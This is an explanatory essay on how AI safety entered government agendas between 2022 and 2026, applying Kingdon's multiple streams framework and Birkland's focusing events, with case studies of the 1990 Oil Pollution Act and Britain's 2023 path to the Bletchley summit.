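# How AI safety reached government agendas: policy entrepreneurs, policy windows and the choice of risks

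## How issues reach a government's agenda

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Until late 2022, the people working on it were mostly a small circle of researchers, charity workers and company staff. Over the next four years it became a subject for international summits, new public institutes, American state laws and a midterm election. Observers disagree about why. Some credit advocates who had proposals ready when an opportunity came. Others think the technology's progress and warnings from AI scientists would have been enough without them. Still others suspect that wealthy funders and AI companies steered officials towards the risks that suited those funders and companies. Governments may also have taken up the subject for their own reasons, such as industrial policy or prestige.

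Each of these is a claim about an agenda, the list of subjects that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Political scientists were arguing about how subjects get onto that list long before the dispute over AI began, and that dispute is easier to follow in their terms.

### Why the list is short

A government's many specialists can process issues in parallel, while its few national leaders process them one after another, a contrast that Thomas Birkland borrows from computing in his conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). According to *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022), policy-makers have almost no time to think any single problem through, so issues and the people promoting them compete for their attention.

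Many bad conditions persist for decades without reaching the government's agenda because people regard them as normal or as nobody's job. Researchers in this field say a condition becomes a "problem" when people come to believe that the government should do something about it. Usually somebody has to persuade them. Herweg and colleagues call these persuaders "problem brokers", and they may be academics, journalists, lobbyists, civil servants or politicians.

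Facts are of limited help to a broker because most conditions are ambiguous. Covid-19 was at once a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy and globalisation. More data can reduce uncertainty about how a virus spreads, but it can't settle which of those four subjects the pandemic belongs to. Framing therefore matters, because it presents an issue so that one aspect of it, and one kind of remedy, stands out. For example, it is easier to argue for vaccines when a pandemic is framed as a health matter, and for limits on lockdowns when it is framed as a civil rights matter.

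### The garbage can

The best-known account of how problems, solutions and politics meet comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in the United States and published his findings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). His theory, the multiple streams framework, grew out of a 1970s theory of organisations.

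Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, drew on studies of universities, which they described as "organized anarchies". Members of such an organisation often discover what they want by acting, have little understanding of how its procedures produce results, and move in and out of decisions as other demands on their time allow. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing arise independently of one another. An occasion for choosing, such as settling a budget or filling a post, is the garbage can, and people throw into it whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution is "an answer actively looking for a question", as when a firm selling computers approaches a payroll department that hasn't noticed a problem.

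Cohen and colleagues also built a small simulation, which shows how quickly attention runs out. Ten decision makers face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Together they supply 5.5 units of energy per period, and a "solution coefficient" of 0.6 leaves 3.3 of those units effective. A choice goes through as soon as

0.6 × (energy spent on the choice so far) ≥ (problems attached to it) × (energy each problem requires).

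Under the heaviest of the three workloads, each problem requires 3.3 units of energy. The entire organisation can deal with only one problem per period, but two new ones arrive in each of the first ten periods. Over the full run, the organisation has 66 effective units of energy and needs all 66 to deal with every problem, so it cannot waste any. The model's rules make waste likely, however, because participants put their energy into whichever available choice looks closest to completion, and problems are attached to choices in the same way.

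### Three streams

Kingdon kept the idea of separate streams, each running more or less independently of the others, but reduced them to three: problems, policies and politics. A think tank may work on a proposal for years while nobody in power is worried about the subject, and an election takes place on schedule whether or not a proposal is ready. Herweg and colleagues treat this independence as a working simplification and do not claim that it always holds. The framework is very popular. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, though they accept the criticism that researchers often use its terms loosely.

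The problem stream is the process by which officials come to see some conditions as problems, and three kinds of information influence it. Indicators are regular measurements, such as the unemployment rate or the number of crimes, and a sharp change in one can cause alarm. Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes, especially those that disappoint. Focusing events are accidents, disasters and crises that suddenly draw wide attention to a problem.

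In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions. They propose, criticise and combine ideas, and slowly get one another used to them, a process Kingdon called "softening up". Most proposals go no further. Those that do tend to be technically feasible and affordable, to fit the specialists' values, and to have some prospect of winning a majority.

The politics stream consists of who holds office, what parties and interest groups will support or fight, and the "national mood", which is what politicians believe the public thinks. An election can transform this stream overnight. The framework came from the study of American politics, but researchers have since applied it to parliamentary systems, the European Union and autocracies. Herweg and colleagues point out that an autocrat who controls the press may be able to ignore a major disaster.

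### Windows, and the people who use them

According to Herweg and colleagues, a subject can rise on the agenda only if officials see a problem, a workable proposal exists, and at least one elected leader, such as the responsible minister, is willing to seek a majority. Even then it may not rise, because the problem, proposal and political support are likely to be joined only during what Kingdon called policy windows, short periods when advocates can get a problem and their solution taken up.

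A window can open through a problem, when an indicator worsens badly or a crisis strikes. A government is especially likely to act if it thinks it could lose the next election over the problem. A window can also open through politics, when a new government takes office or the national mood swings. It cannot open through the policy stream, so supporters of even a very good proposal have to wait for a change in problems or politics.

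Policy entrepreneurs tie the problem, the solution and the political opportunity together, a process called coupling. They may work inside or outside government, and they invest time, money or reputation in promoting a proposal or an idea. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote Kingdon's description of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". Entrepreneurs adapt their arguments to the policy window, so they argue after a disaster that a favourite proposal would have prevented it, and after an election that the same proposal is what the new government promised its voters.

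This reverses the textbook order, in which officials notice a problem, ask for options and pick the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that this order rarely works because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has time to consider options from scratch. A solution therefore needs to exist before the problem gets attention. Petridou and colleagues also list a ready solution as a requirement for success, along with a story that policy-makers find attractive and a moment when they are willing to listen.

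Policy windows close for several reasons. Journalists and the public move on, and the politicians who promised to act may lose their jobs. The costs of acting also become clearer with time. The economist Anthony Downs described this in 1972 as a cycle in which "alarmed discovery" of a problem gives way to a sober assessment of those costs. Birkland notes that sensible opponents, knowing the alarm will pass, simply slow things down until it does.

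### Getting attention and getting a decision

A subject can hold officials' attention for years without coming to a vote. Kingdon therefore distinguished the general agenda from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects up for a decision. Once successful coupling puts a proposal on the decision agenda, an elected official must assemble a majority for it through package deals, concessions and some manipulation.

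Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats implementation as a separate phase from agenda setting and adoption, with its own obstacles and often a gap between the policy adopted and the outcome. A group could therefore have put AI safety on the agenda even if no law followed, and a law could pass and change very little.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon defined "focusing event" so broadly that nearly anything that gets noticed qualifies. It could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policy-maker's personal experience. One symbol he cited was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine.

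Later researchers mostly use a narrower one, which Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, set out in 1997. It has five parts:

- The event is sudden. A trend that builds over months or years belongs with the indicators.
- It is relatively rare. People get used to things that happen every week.
- One can reasonably call it harmful, or say that it reveals the possibility of greater harm in future. A near miss can qualify.
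- The harm, actual or potential, falls mainly on a definable place or community of interest.
- Policy-makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials cannot quietly manage the matter before anyone asks about it.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether a given disaster will focus attention. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) concluded that Covid-19 does not meet the definition, even though it dominated the agenda of Congress, because experts had expected something like it, it spread over months, and it was not confined to one place. Birkland's 2019 paper also excludes events that participants plan in advance for their own advantage, such as a protest rally. An international summit does not qualify for the same reason, since its host picks the date and writes the programme, though it may still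 draw a great deal of attention.

Attention after an event does not reliably lead to policy. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, partly because rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single disaster tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience accumulates over several disasters.

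### The Exxon Valdez and a bill that was already written

American oil-spill law shows most of these parts working, and also how long they can fail to work. In 1975 Congress began considering a fund, financed by the oil industry, to pay for cleanup and compensate victims when the spiller's liability ran out or the spiller was unknown. Walter Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible, described what followed with some exasperation in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). His committee had approved a version of the bill in every Congress since 1975, and the full House had passed a version in five of those Congresses. The Senate had passed bills twice, but no version had become law.

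The main obstacle was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Jones's committee wanted one national system, while defenders of the states' own cleanup funds and liability rules wanted to keep them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023) identifies another dispute, over whether tankers should have double hulls.

For most of this period the problem was well known and the proposal was ready, but the political conditions were unfavorable. The *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket in December 1976 and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons. The House responded by passing a bill 322 to 59, but the Senate passed its own bill ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile the two. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany, and in 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and leaked for nine months.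 By then Congress's attention had shifted to toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State. Jones and his allies attached their provisions to the hazardous-waste bill of 1980, but negotiators removed them. The waste law also took the nickname "Superfund", which had previously referred to the oil fund. Senate leaders promised quick action in the next Congress but then lost their majority, and the new Reagan administration opposed the bill until 1984.

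On 16 March 1989 Jones introduced the bill again, as H.R. 1465. Eight days later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. It was the largest American spill until then, but by volume it ranks only 35th among tanker spills worldwide since 1967, according to the Congressional Research Service. Size can hardly explain the spill's effect, and Birkland puts more weight on the setting and on television, which let Americans watch oil spread over what they thought of as untouched wilderness. He doubts that the same accident twenty years earlier would have had the same influence.

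Even so, the law took almost seventeen months to enact. Jones's committee approved the bill on 21 June 1989, after he won an argument about preemption by 26 votes to 16. Within three days of that vote, ships had spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel. The House passed the bill in November by 375 to 5, according to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, an anniversary page by NOAA, the American oceans agency. In June 1990, Crow (1990) reported in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, a column in the oil trade press, that little had happened since House and Senate negotiators began trying to reconcile their texts. He guessed that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might get them moving. Congress then passed the final text with no votes against it, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990. The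 Act gave federal agencies clear authority over cleanup, widened the damages a spiller must pay for, and phased in double hulls. Jones lost on preemption, as the Act left states free to impose additional liability.

*In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, an analysis from the period, called a comprehensive law an "unlikely development" before the spill, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues likewise credit the spill with breaking the deadlock. That seems right but incomplete, because much of the work was done before the accident. There was already a bill, the administration had favoured the idea since 1984, and in 1986 Congress had enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel, to take effect once it created the fund. Further spills occurred whenever momentum faded. The record fits well with Birkland's later view that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not make new policy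 on their own.

Grumbles and Manley (1995), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, place the case in a longer pattern of crises followed by laws. Love Canal led to the Superfund statute, and the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, led to an American law on emergency planning. Their list contains only crises that produced laws. Jones's history describes three large spills between 1976 and 1979 after which his comprehensive bill still failed, which anyone who started from 1989 would miss.

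### Extreme risks and present harms

Spilled oil is easy to see, but the harms people discuss as AI safety issues vary much more in how visible they are. Much of the political argument is about a distinction between two groups of these harms.

Extreme risks are possible large-scale harms from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of a system or a system helping someone build a weapon that could kill very many people. Present harms are those AI is already causing, including discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and harm to children.

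Present harms usually enter the problem stream through victims who can testify and through complaints and court cases that can be counted. The evidence for extreme risks consists mostly of laboratory tests, forecasts and incidents that might have gone worse, so a good deal depends on whether officials trust the people interpreting it. Birkland's definition of a focusing event can include one that only reveals the possibility of future harm, so an incident that does little damage might still draw attention to an extreme risk. The two groups of risks also overlap. A system that helps criminals commit small frauds may help others carry out much larger attacks, and the same testing body can look for both. But if officials can attend to only a few subjects, advocates for either group have some reason to worry that the other will crowd them out.

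### Main dates, 2022–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
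| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 1 August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws |
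| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs the AI safety law SB 53 |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| 3 November 2026 | Scheduled date of the US midterm elections |

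## The case that advocates used an open window

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many ministers and legislators needed a view on advanced AI for the first time. According to the first explanation of AI safety's rise, most of them had no settled idea of what the problem was or what a government could do about it. A small group of researchers and charity workers had spent years on both questions. They presented extreme risks to officials as the problem and proposed some measures to deal with them. In Britain, for example, a newspaper published an essay about the danger in 2023, and the government hosted an international summit later that year.

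In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, writes that organisations worried about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it, although he criticises what they did next.

The claim is that without these organisations, officials would have responded to the public's interest in ChatGPT by focusing on other subjects, such as jobs or competition with China, and would have paid much less attention to extreme risks. Nobody claims that the organisations created that interest.

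### A plan from 2019

Some of the preparation is on record. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) applied Kingdon's framework to AI risk three and a half years before ChatGPT. Brandon Perry was an independent researcher, and Risto Uuk worked for the Estonian branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. They complained that their colleagues had written plenty of proposals for reducing catastrophic risk from AI but had hardly asked how a government would adopt one.

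For the problem stream, they suggested a list of indicators that politicians would care about, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. They also wanted the field to learn how to exploit focusing events, such as the Go program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol, which caused much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. They expected few of the field's own ideas to survive the policy stream. For the politics stream, they sensibly advised against proposing a larger role for the United Nations to a nationalist government, which might instead be interested in a bilateral agreement on preventing accidents.

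Perry and Uuk also noted that the harms of AI seemed remote and abstract, so few members of the public had a reason to organise around them, which left the subject to specialists. Perry and Uuk expected a dispute over AI safety standards to involve mainly regulators, experts and businesses, whereas a basic income, which they also counted as a way of reducing AI risk, would divide the whole country. This strengthens the case for advocates, because a few well-prepared people have a better chance of influencing a dispute among specialists than a national controversy.

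The essay shows that some advocates knew the theory and meant to use it, but it can't show that they carried out the plan. Much of it is questions for later research, including how many policy windows the field would ever get.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warned of a "closing window of opportunity", because they expected public perceptions and stakeholders' interests to become harder to change as the field grew older. They advised researchers worried about present harms and those worried about the long term to cooperate on measures both could support, without first settling their disagreements. As a precedent, they cited the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with American policy-makers and Soviet colleagues, and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

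### What American officials already had

The explanation also requires officials to have been short of ideas. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides evidence to test this for the United States. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected on its website. He worked through about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events, indicators and groups of people they mentioned.

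He then classified labels as "traditional" if they concerned economic growth, security or technical progress, and "transformative" if they concerned social or ethical aims. He called subjects such as privacy and safety "hybrid", because officials often justified attention to them on economic grounds. He calculated each label's share within every document before making comparisons, so that a few very long documents would not dominate the results.

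Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Almost 96% of the focusing events were traditional. The documents hardly mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition and wrongful arrests, or the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Only 13 documents treated public opinion as a factor.

Schiff offers several tentative reasons why ethical concerns so rarely became measures. Officials often had no workable method. In 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, reported broad agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics, but said it was unclear how. More sweeping demands, such as redistributive taxes, went beyond what American policy-makers would accept. Agencies also interpreted their duties in light of their usual work, so the road safety agency considered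 crashes but not inequality. He concluded that policy entrepreneurs who could turn their concerns into concrete proposals might find officials willing to listen. Supporters of the first explanation say this happened two years after his documents end.

His findings only partly support them. Loss of human control is not among the sixteen problems that came up often enough for him to include, though "safety" and "value alignment" may cover some of it. Advocates do seem to have brought something new on that subject. But federal agencies already had solutions, including risk assessment, monitoring and reporting, and technical standards. Anyone who came to Washington in 2023 with a proposal to test AI models was extending an approach that agencies had recommended for years. It is an exaggeration to say that American officials had neither a problem nor a solution.

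Schiff acknowledges the study's limits. He did all the labelling himself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. Most of the documents come from the executive branch and contain little evidence about Congress or private lobbying.

### How policy entrepreneurs work

Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, quote Kingdon's description of persistent entrepreneurs giving talks, writing position papers, drafting bills, testifying to committees and having lunch with people. AI policy provides an example of each of entrepreneurs' main techniques, although some are better documented than others.

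Advocates had begun preparing people to accept their proposals long before ChatGPT. In 2019 Perry and Uuk listed proposals going back to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy called for a complete moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Others had suggested an international treaty and university review boards. The idea of stopping research was more than twenty years old when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023.

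Perry and Uuk use the campaign against autonomous weapons as an example of framing. The media paid little attention when campaigners warned about "armed quadcopters". The campaigners then renamed the machines "slaughterbots" and released a short film, which received substantial coverage. Perry and Uuk thought advocates might have to accept such tactics to succeed, but wondered how the tactics would affect the field in the long run.

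Advocates who supply ready text save a busy legislator the work of turning a concern into a legal provision. The closest example is the EU's AI Act. According to Leicht, safety advocates concentrated on getting rules for general-purpose AI into the Act, which was already under negotiation, and the final law contains such rules. He doesn't say who wrote them, so this is weaker evidence than a draft bill credited to an advocate.

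People trusted by both experts and officials can broker between them. Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI while she and Maas were writing a paper about how researchers could influence policy. She disclosed the role in the paper and stated that she had used no information obtained through it.

Perry and Uuk told the field to plan how to get "the right people into the right places", and funders later paid for fellowships that put AI specialists in government offices. A person inside a minister's or legislator's office can spot an opportunity early and get a proposal to someone who can act on it. Perry and Uuk also suggested working on near-term AI issues to build the contacts that work on existential risk would need later, which people mainly concerned with those near-term issues might dislike.

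Finally, advocates can choose the venue. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when supporters of SB 1047 asked the California legislature to regulate frontier AI in 2024. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) use the term "subsystem shopping" in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, their study of early American AI policymaking. A subsystem is the set of officials, experts and interest groups who deal with one area of policy, and some may be more receptive to an issue than others. Perry and Uuk mention a bolder option, in which policy entrepreneurs create a new decision point that they can influence. AI safety institutes fit that description fairly well, at least where governments rely on their advice.

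### The stock of solutions in 2023

Four measures were under discussion by 2023. The least controversial was model testing, in which specialists try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and report how far they got. A government can set up an institute to run these tests or require companies to run them.

Compute thresholds decide which models a rule covers. "Compute" here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a common approximation is

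training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 10 trillion tokens of training text (words and pieces of words) takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report to the government. Officials like this measure because a company can calculate it before training begins, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

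Licensing would restrict developers most, since they would need the government's permission to train or release a powerful model. Under incident reporting, which is much less demanding, companies or users tell a central body when a system fails, so that someone can notice patterns. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, already had a database of such incidents by 2020, though Schiff found almost no trace of it in the federal documents.

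Some of these proposals meet Kingdon's criteria for survival better than others. Testing and incident reporting are feasible and fairly cheap, and they resemble things agencies already do. Licensing gives officials a veto over a product, which many American politicians would dislike on principle, and it requires those officials to know what a safe model looks like. A compute threshold has no effect until someone attaches a duty to it.

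Political scientists call the people who gather around a policy instrument an "instrument constituency". Its members want governments to use the instrument, and they look for problems it might solve. Emissions trading is the classic case. A network of environmental economists, consultants and think tanks developed it, along with businesses that hoped to profit from the new markets. Members believe in the instrument, but they may also gain jobs and standing as it spreads.

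Model testing has attracted a constituency of this kind. The same specialists, with much the same equipment, can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, can hack, or tends to deceive users. If a government loses interest in one danger, they can offer to test for another. Britain's AI Safety Institute kept testing models after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

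The people and methods were available, which helps explain how governments could act so quickly in 2023. It also means a government may get the measure specialists know how to provide, even if the problem requires something else. Testing frontier models, for example, does little for someone whose job application was unfairly rejected by an older, much simpler program.

### A small window and large ambitions

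Leicht accepts that advocates used the window but doubts that they gained much. When he assessed the results in December 2024, SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's executive order was in danger, which also threatened the power of the American AI Safety Institute. The EU had passed its AI Act but lost much political goodwill in the process, and the French government seemed intent on obstructing safety efforts. Only Britain's new government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments. Leicht thought it far from obvious that the advocates' work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

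He blames the timing for much of this. The window opened before most of the dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates had to describe vividly harms that nobody had yet seen. Their organisations usually hedged carefully, but busy officials remembered the dire scenarios and forgot the qualifications. The example of AI-assisted pathogens made the risk easy to picture, and some decision-makers came away believing the danger was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risks, advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility.

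Rules against future dangers also burden companies immediately, because they have to file reports. The benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, perhaps years later, which voters can't see.

Alliances also caused problems for advocates. They had wanted only the general-purpose provisions of the AI Act, but when the whole bill nearly failed they joined a broad civil society coalition to save it, which associated them with parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents say that the bill's supporters just wanted to slow AI down. Conversely, when advocates asked for testing requirements that leading AI companies favoured, critics accused them of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Stix and Maas had recommended alliances across such divisions, but Leicht's account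 suggests that they underestimated the drawbacks.

He would have used the window to build and protect AI safety institutes, which governments can set up with little resistance and which can advise with authority when the next crisis comes. He concedes that this advice assumes danger will increase fairly gradually. Waiting for a better moment is a poor plan if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

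Seven weeks after Leicht's article, President Trump revoked the Biden order, much as Leicht had feared. Leicht had also predicted that opposition in California would be more effective the second time, but it did not stop SB 53, a narrower safety law that the state enacted exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047. If Leicht is right that the advocates' mistakes set back safety policy, then the advocates had real influence, which would support the first explanation. But he assumes that influence and does not test it against other causes.

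### Can the framework fail?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the framework explains nothing. Someone using it can say that a window must have opened if AI safety rises on the agenda, that the window closed if AI safety falls, and that the entrepreneur may have lacked skill if nothing happens. Herweg and colleagues quote Cairney and Zahariadis's complaint that the framework can become a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation". Cairney (2017) traces the problem to the framework's flexible concepts, which make it popular but can fit almost any case.

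The AI literature shows how flexible the idea of a policy window is. Stix and Maas saw a window closing in 2021. Schiff, whose documents end in 2020, wrote that it had not yet closed. Leicht describes a window opening in late 2022. They can hardly all mean the same window. Stix and Maas seem to mean the early years of a field, before opinions harden, while Leicht means a burst of political attention. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* lists possible reasons for the later loss of interest, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition. A careless analyst could call any of these the closing of the window.

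Defenders of the multiple streams framework reply by stating in advance what they expect to observe. Herweg and colleagues' core hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They also specify the evidence needed for each part. To show that officials saw a problem, a researcher needs interviews, speeches or memoirs in which they describe it as one. The researcher must also name the politician who was ready to seek a majority, and show what the entrepreneur invested. One study identified the head of the American environmental agency as an entrepreneur partly by comparing the number of speeches she gave on climate change with her predecessors' totals.

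Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, proposed a stricter condition for a problem to open a window: it must threaten politicians' re-election. In Germany, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's first government promised to reduce unemployment to a specific number but turned to the problem only half a year before the next election. Statements by Peter Hartz, who led the commission on labour reform, suggest that Schröder by then thought his re-election depended on the issue.

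The best tests are windows that open without bringing the change advocates wanted, like the oil spills that produced no law. An analysis of British Rail examined six windows between 1974 and 1992, as well as the privatisation that finally came in 1993.

This answers part of the objection. The hypothesis is worded as "more likely", so a single contrary case can't refute it. Herweg and colleagues also admit that researchers still tend to treat coupling as a black box. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, adds that the framework neglects situations in which nobody knows how large a risk is and decision-makers fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. Extreme risks from AI fit this description.

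The core hypothesis makes at least three testable predictions about AI. One is that extreme risks rose furthest on government agendas where advocates had a proposal and access to a senior politician. ChatGPT became available in much of the world at about the same time, so a comparison between countries can hold the technology roughly constant. If extreme risks rose just as far in countries where no such advocates were at work, the technology and the publicity around it were probably enough on their own.

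If advocates supplied the solutions, the measures governments adopted in 2023 and 2024 should also match proposals that advocates had circulated before November 2022, in detail as well as in general aim. A general resemblance would prove little, because American agencies were already recommending risk assessment and reporting before 2021. The explanation would be seriously weakened if drafts and correspondence showed that civil servants worked mainly from their own earlier papers or from companies' suggestions.

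The framework's last prediction is that advocates should fail when a stream is missing, however hard they work. At the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order, Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety". If the framework is right, extreme risks should have stayed off the White House's agenda from then until there was an alarming incident, a worsening indicator, a shift in the national mood or a change of personnel. It would count against the framework if they returned without any of these. A return straight after an incident would fit the framework, but it would fit equally well with the view that events set the agenda and advocates merely take the credit.

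## Britain in 2023, from a newspaper essay to a summit

Britain moved faster than any other country in 2023. In March its government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. By November it had hosted an international summit on the most advanced models and founded an institute to test them. There is plenty of evidence about what Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his officials did in those eight months, but much less about who persuaded them, and some of that comes from anonymous sources.

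### A white paper, an essay and £100 million

On 29 March, a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the government published a white paper setting out plans it called "pro-innovation". Seger's *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (2024) summarises the white paper's five principles as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. Existing regulators would apply them, each in its own field. They got no new powers and at first had no legal duty to follow the principles, though the government meant to add one when Parliament had time.

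So the policy stream already contained a solution written by officials. It suited present harms better than extreme risks. A medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but no regulator was responsible for examining a general-purpose model before its release.

On 13 April the *Financial Times* published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. He argued that a few companies were racing, with very little oversight, to build systems they might not be able to control, and that governments should step in. Hogarth was an outside advocate working on the problem stream, in a newspaper that ministers read.

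Hogarth had tried to influence AI policy before, with a different argument. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, recalls his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", in which he predicted that countries would compete over talent, computing power and data. He also asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and whether it might even buy the company back. Hogarth's work could therefore appeal both to ministers who cared about national strength and to those who worried about catastrophe.

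Eleven days after the *Financial Times* essay, the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. The essay probably didn't prompt the funding, because governments seldom find £100 million in eleven days and the money had another stated purpose. According to the title of the press release, it would help Britain "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. AI Now cites the same release as an example of ministers' talk of "sovereign capabilities", a term from industrial policy.

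In October, The Spectator instead attributed the taskforce to concern over the speed of AI progress. That fairly described the taskforce by then, but the government's own announcement is better evidence of its purpose in April. The announcement's title mentions safety mainly as an adjective, rather than as the taskforce's purpose.

### The meeting in Downing Street

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Extreme risks now appeared in an official document with the Prime Minister's name on it. The taskforce still had its April job of improving Britain's AI capability and public services, but according to the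 statement it would also "advance approaches to AI safety".

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on two unnamed people with knowledge of it. According to them, the talk began politely with economic opportunities, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit that Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to agree that the taskforce could test their models before release.

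If this is accurate, Sunak did the coupling himself. He had the problem, as the executives themselves had described it, and a body that could act on it. As Prime Minister, he could commit the government to both. But the account is hard to reconcile with the dates. The Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement on extinction until 30 May, six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed it earlier and Sunak may have heard about it, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

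The invitation to the summit is also doubtful. The joint statement mentions no summit, only that Britain was "well placed to lead" international discussion. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken six days after the summit ended, he said that the Prime Minister had decided "in the summer" to hold it. Perhaps officials already had a plan in May that Sunak had not yet approved. The promise of access is less doubtful, because Sunak announced it publicly on 12 June.

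### Hogarth goes inside

Sunak announced the summit in June. By then hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the extinction statement, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic". In a speech to a London technology conference on 12 June, Sunak cited the warnings of AI's "very pioneers" and said that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety.

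This moved the politics stream, because the prime minister had now publicly committed himself to the subject, though not to any law. Sunak still says that AI needs a prime minister's backing. He told Elliott (2026), in the interview *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and that AI should be one of three. He now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, so he has some incentive to describe it that way.

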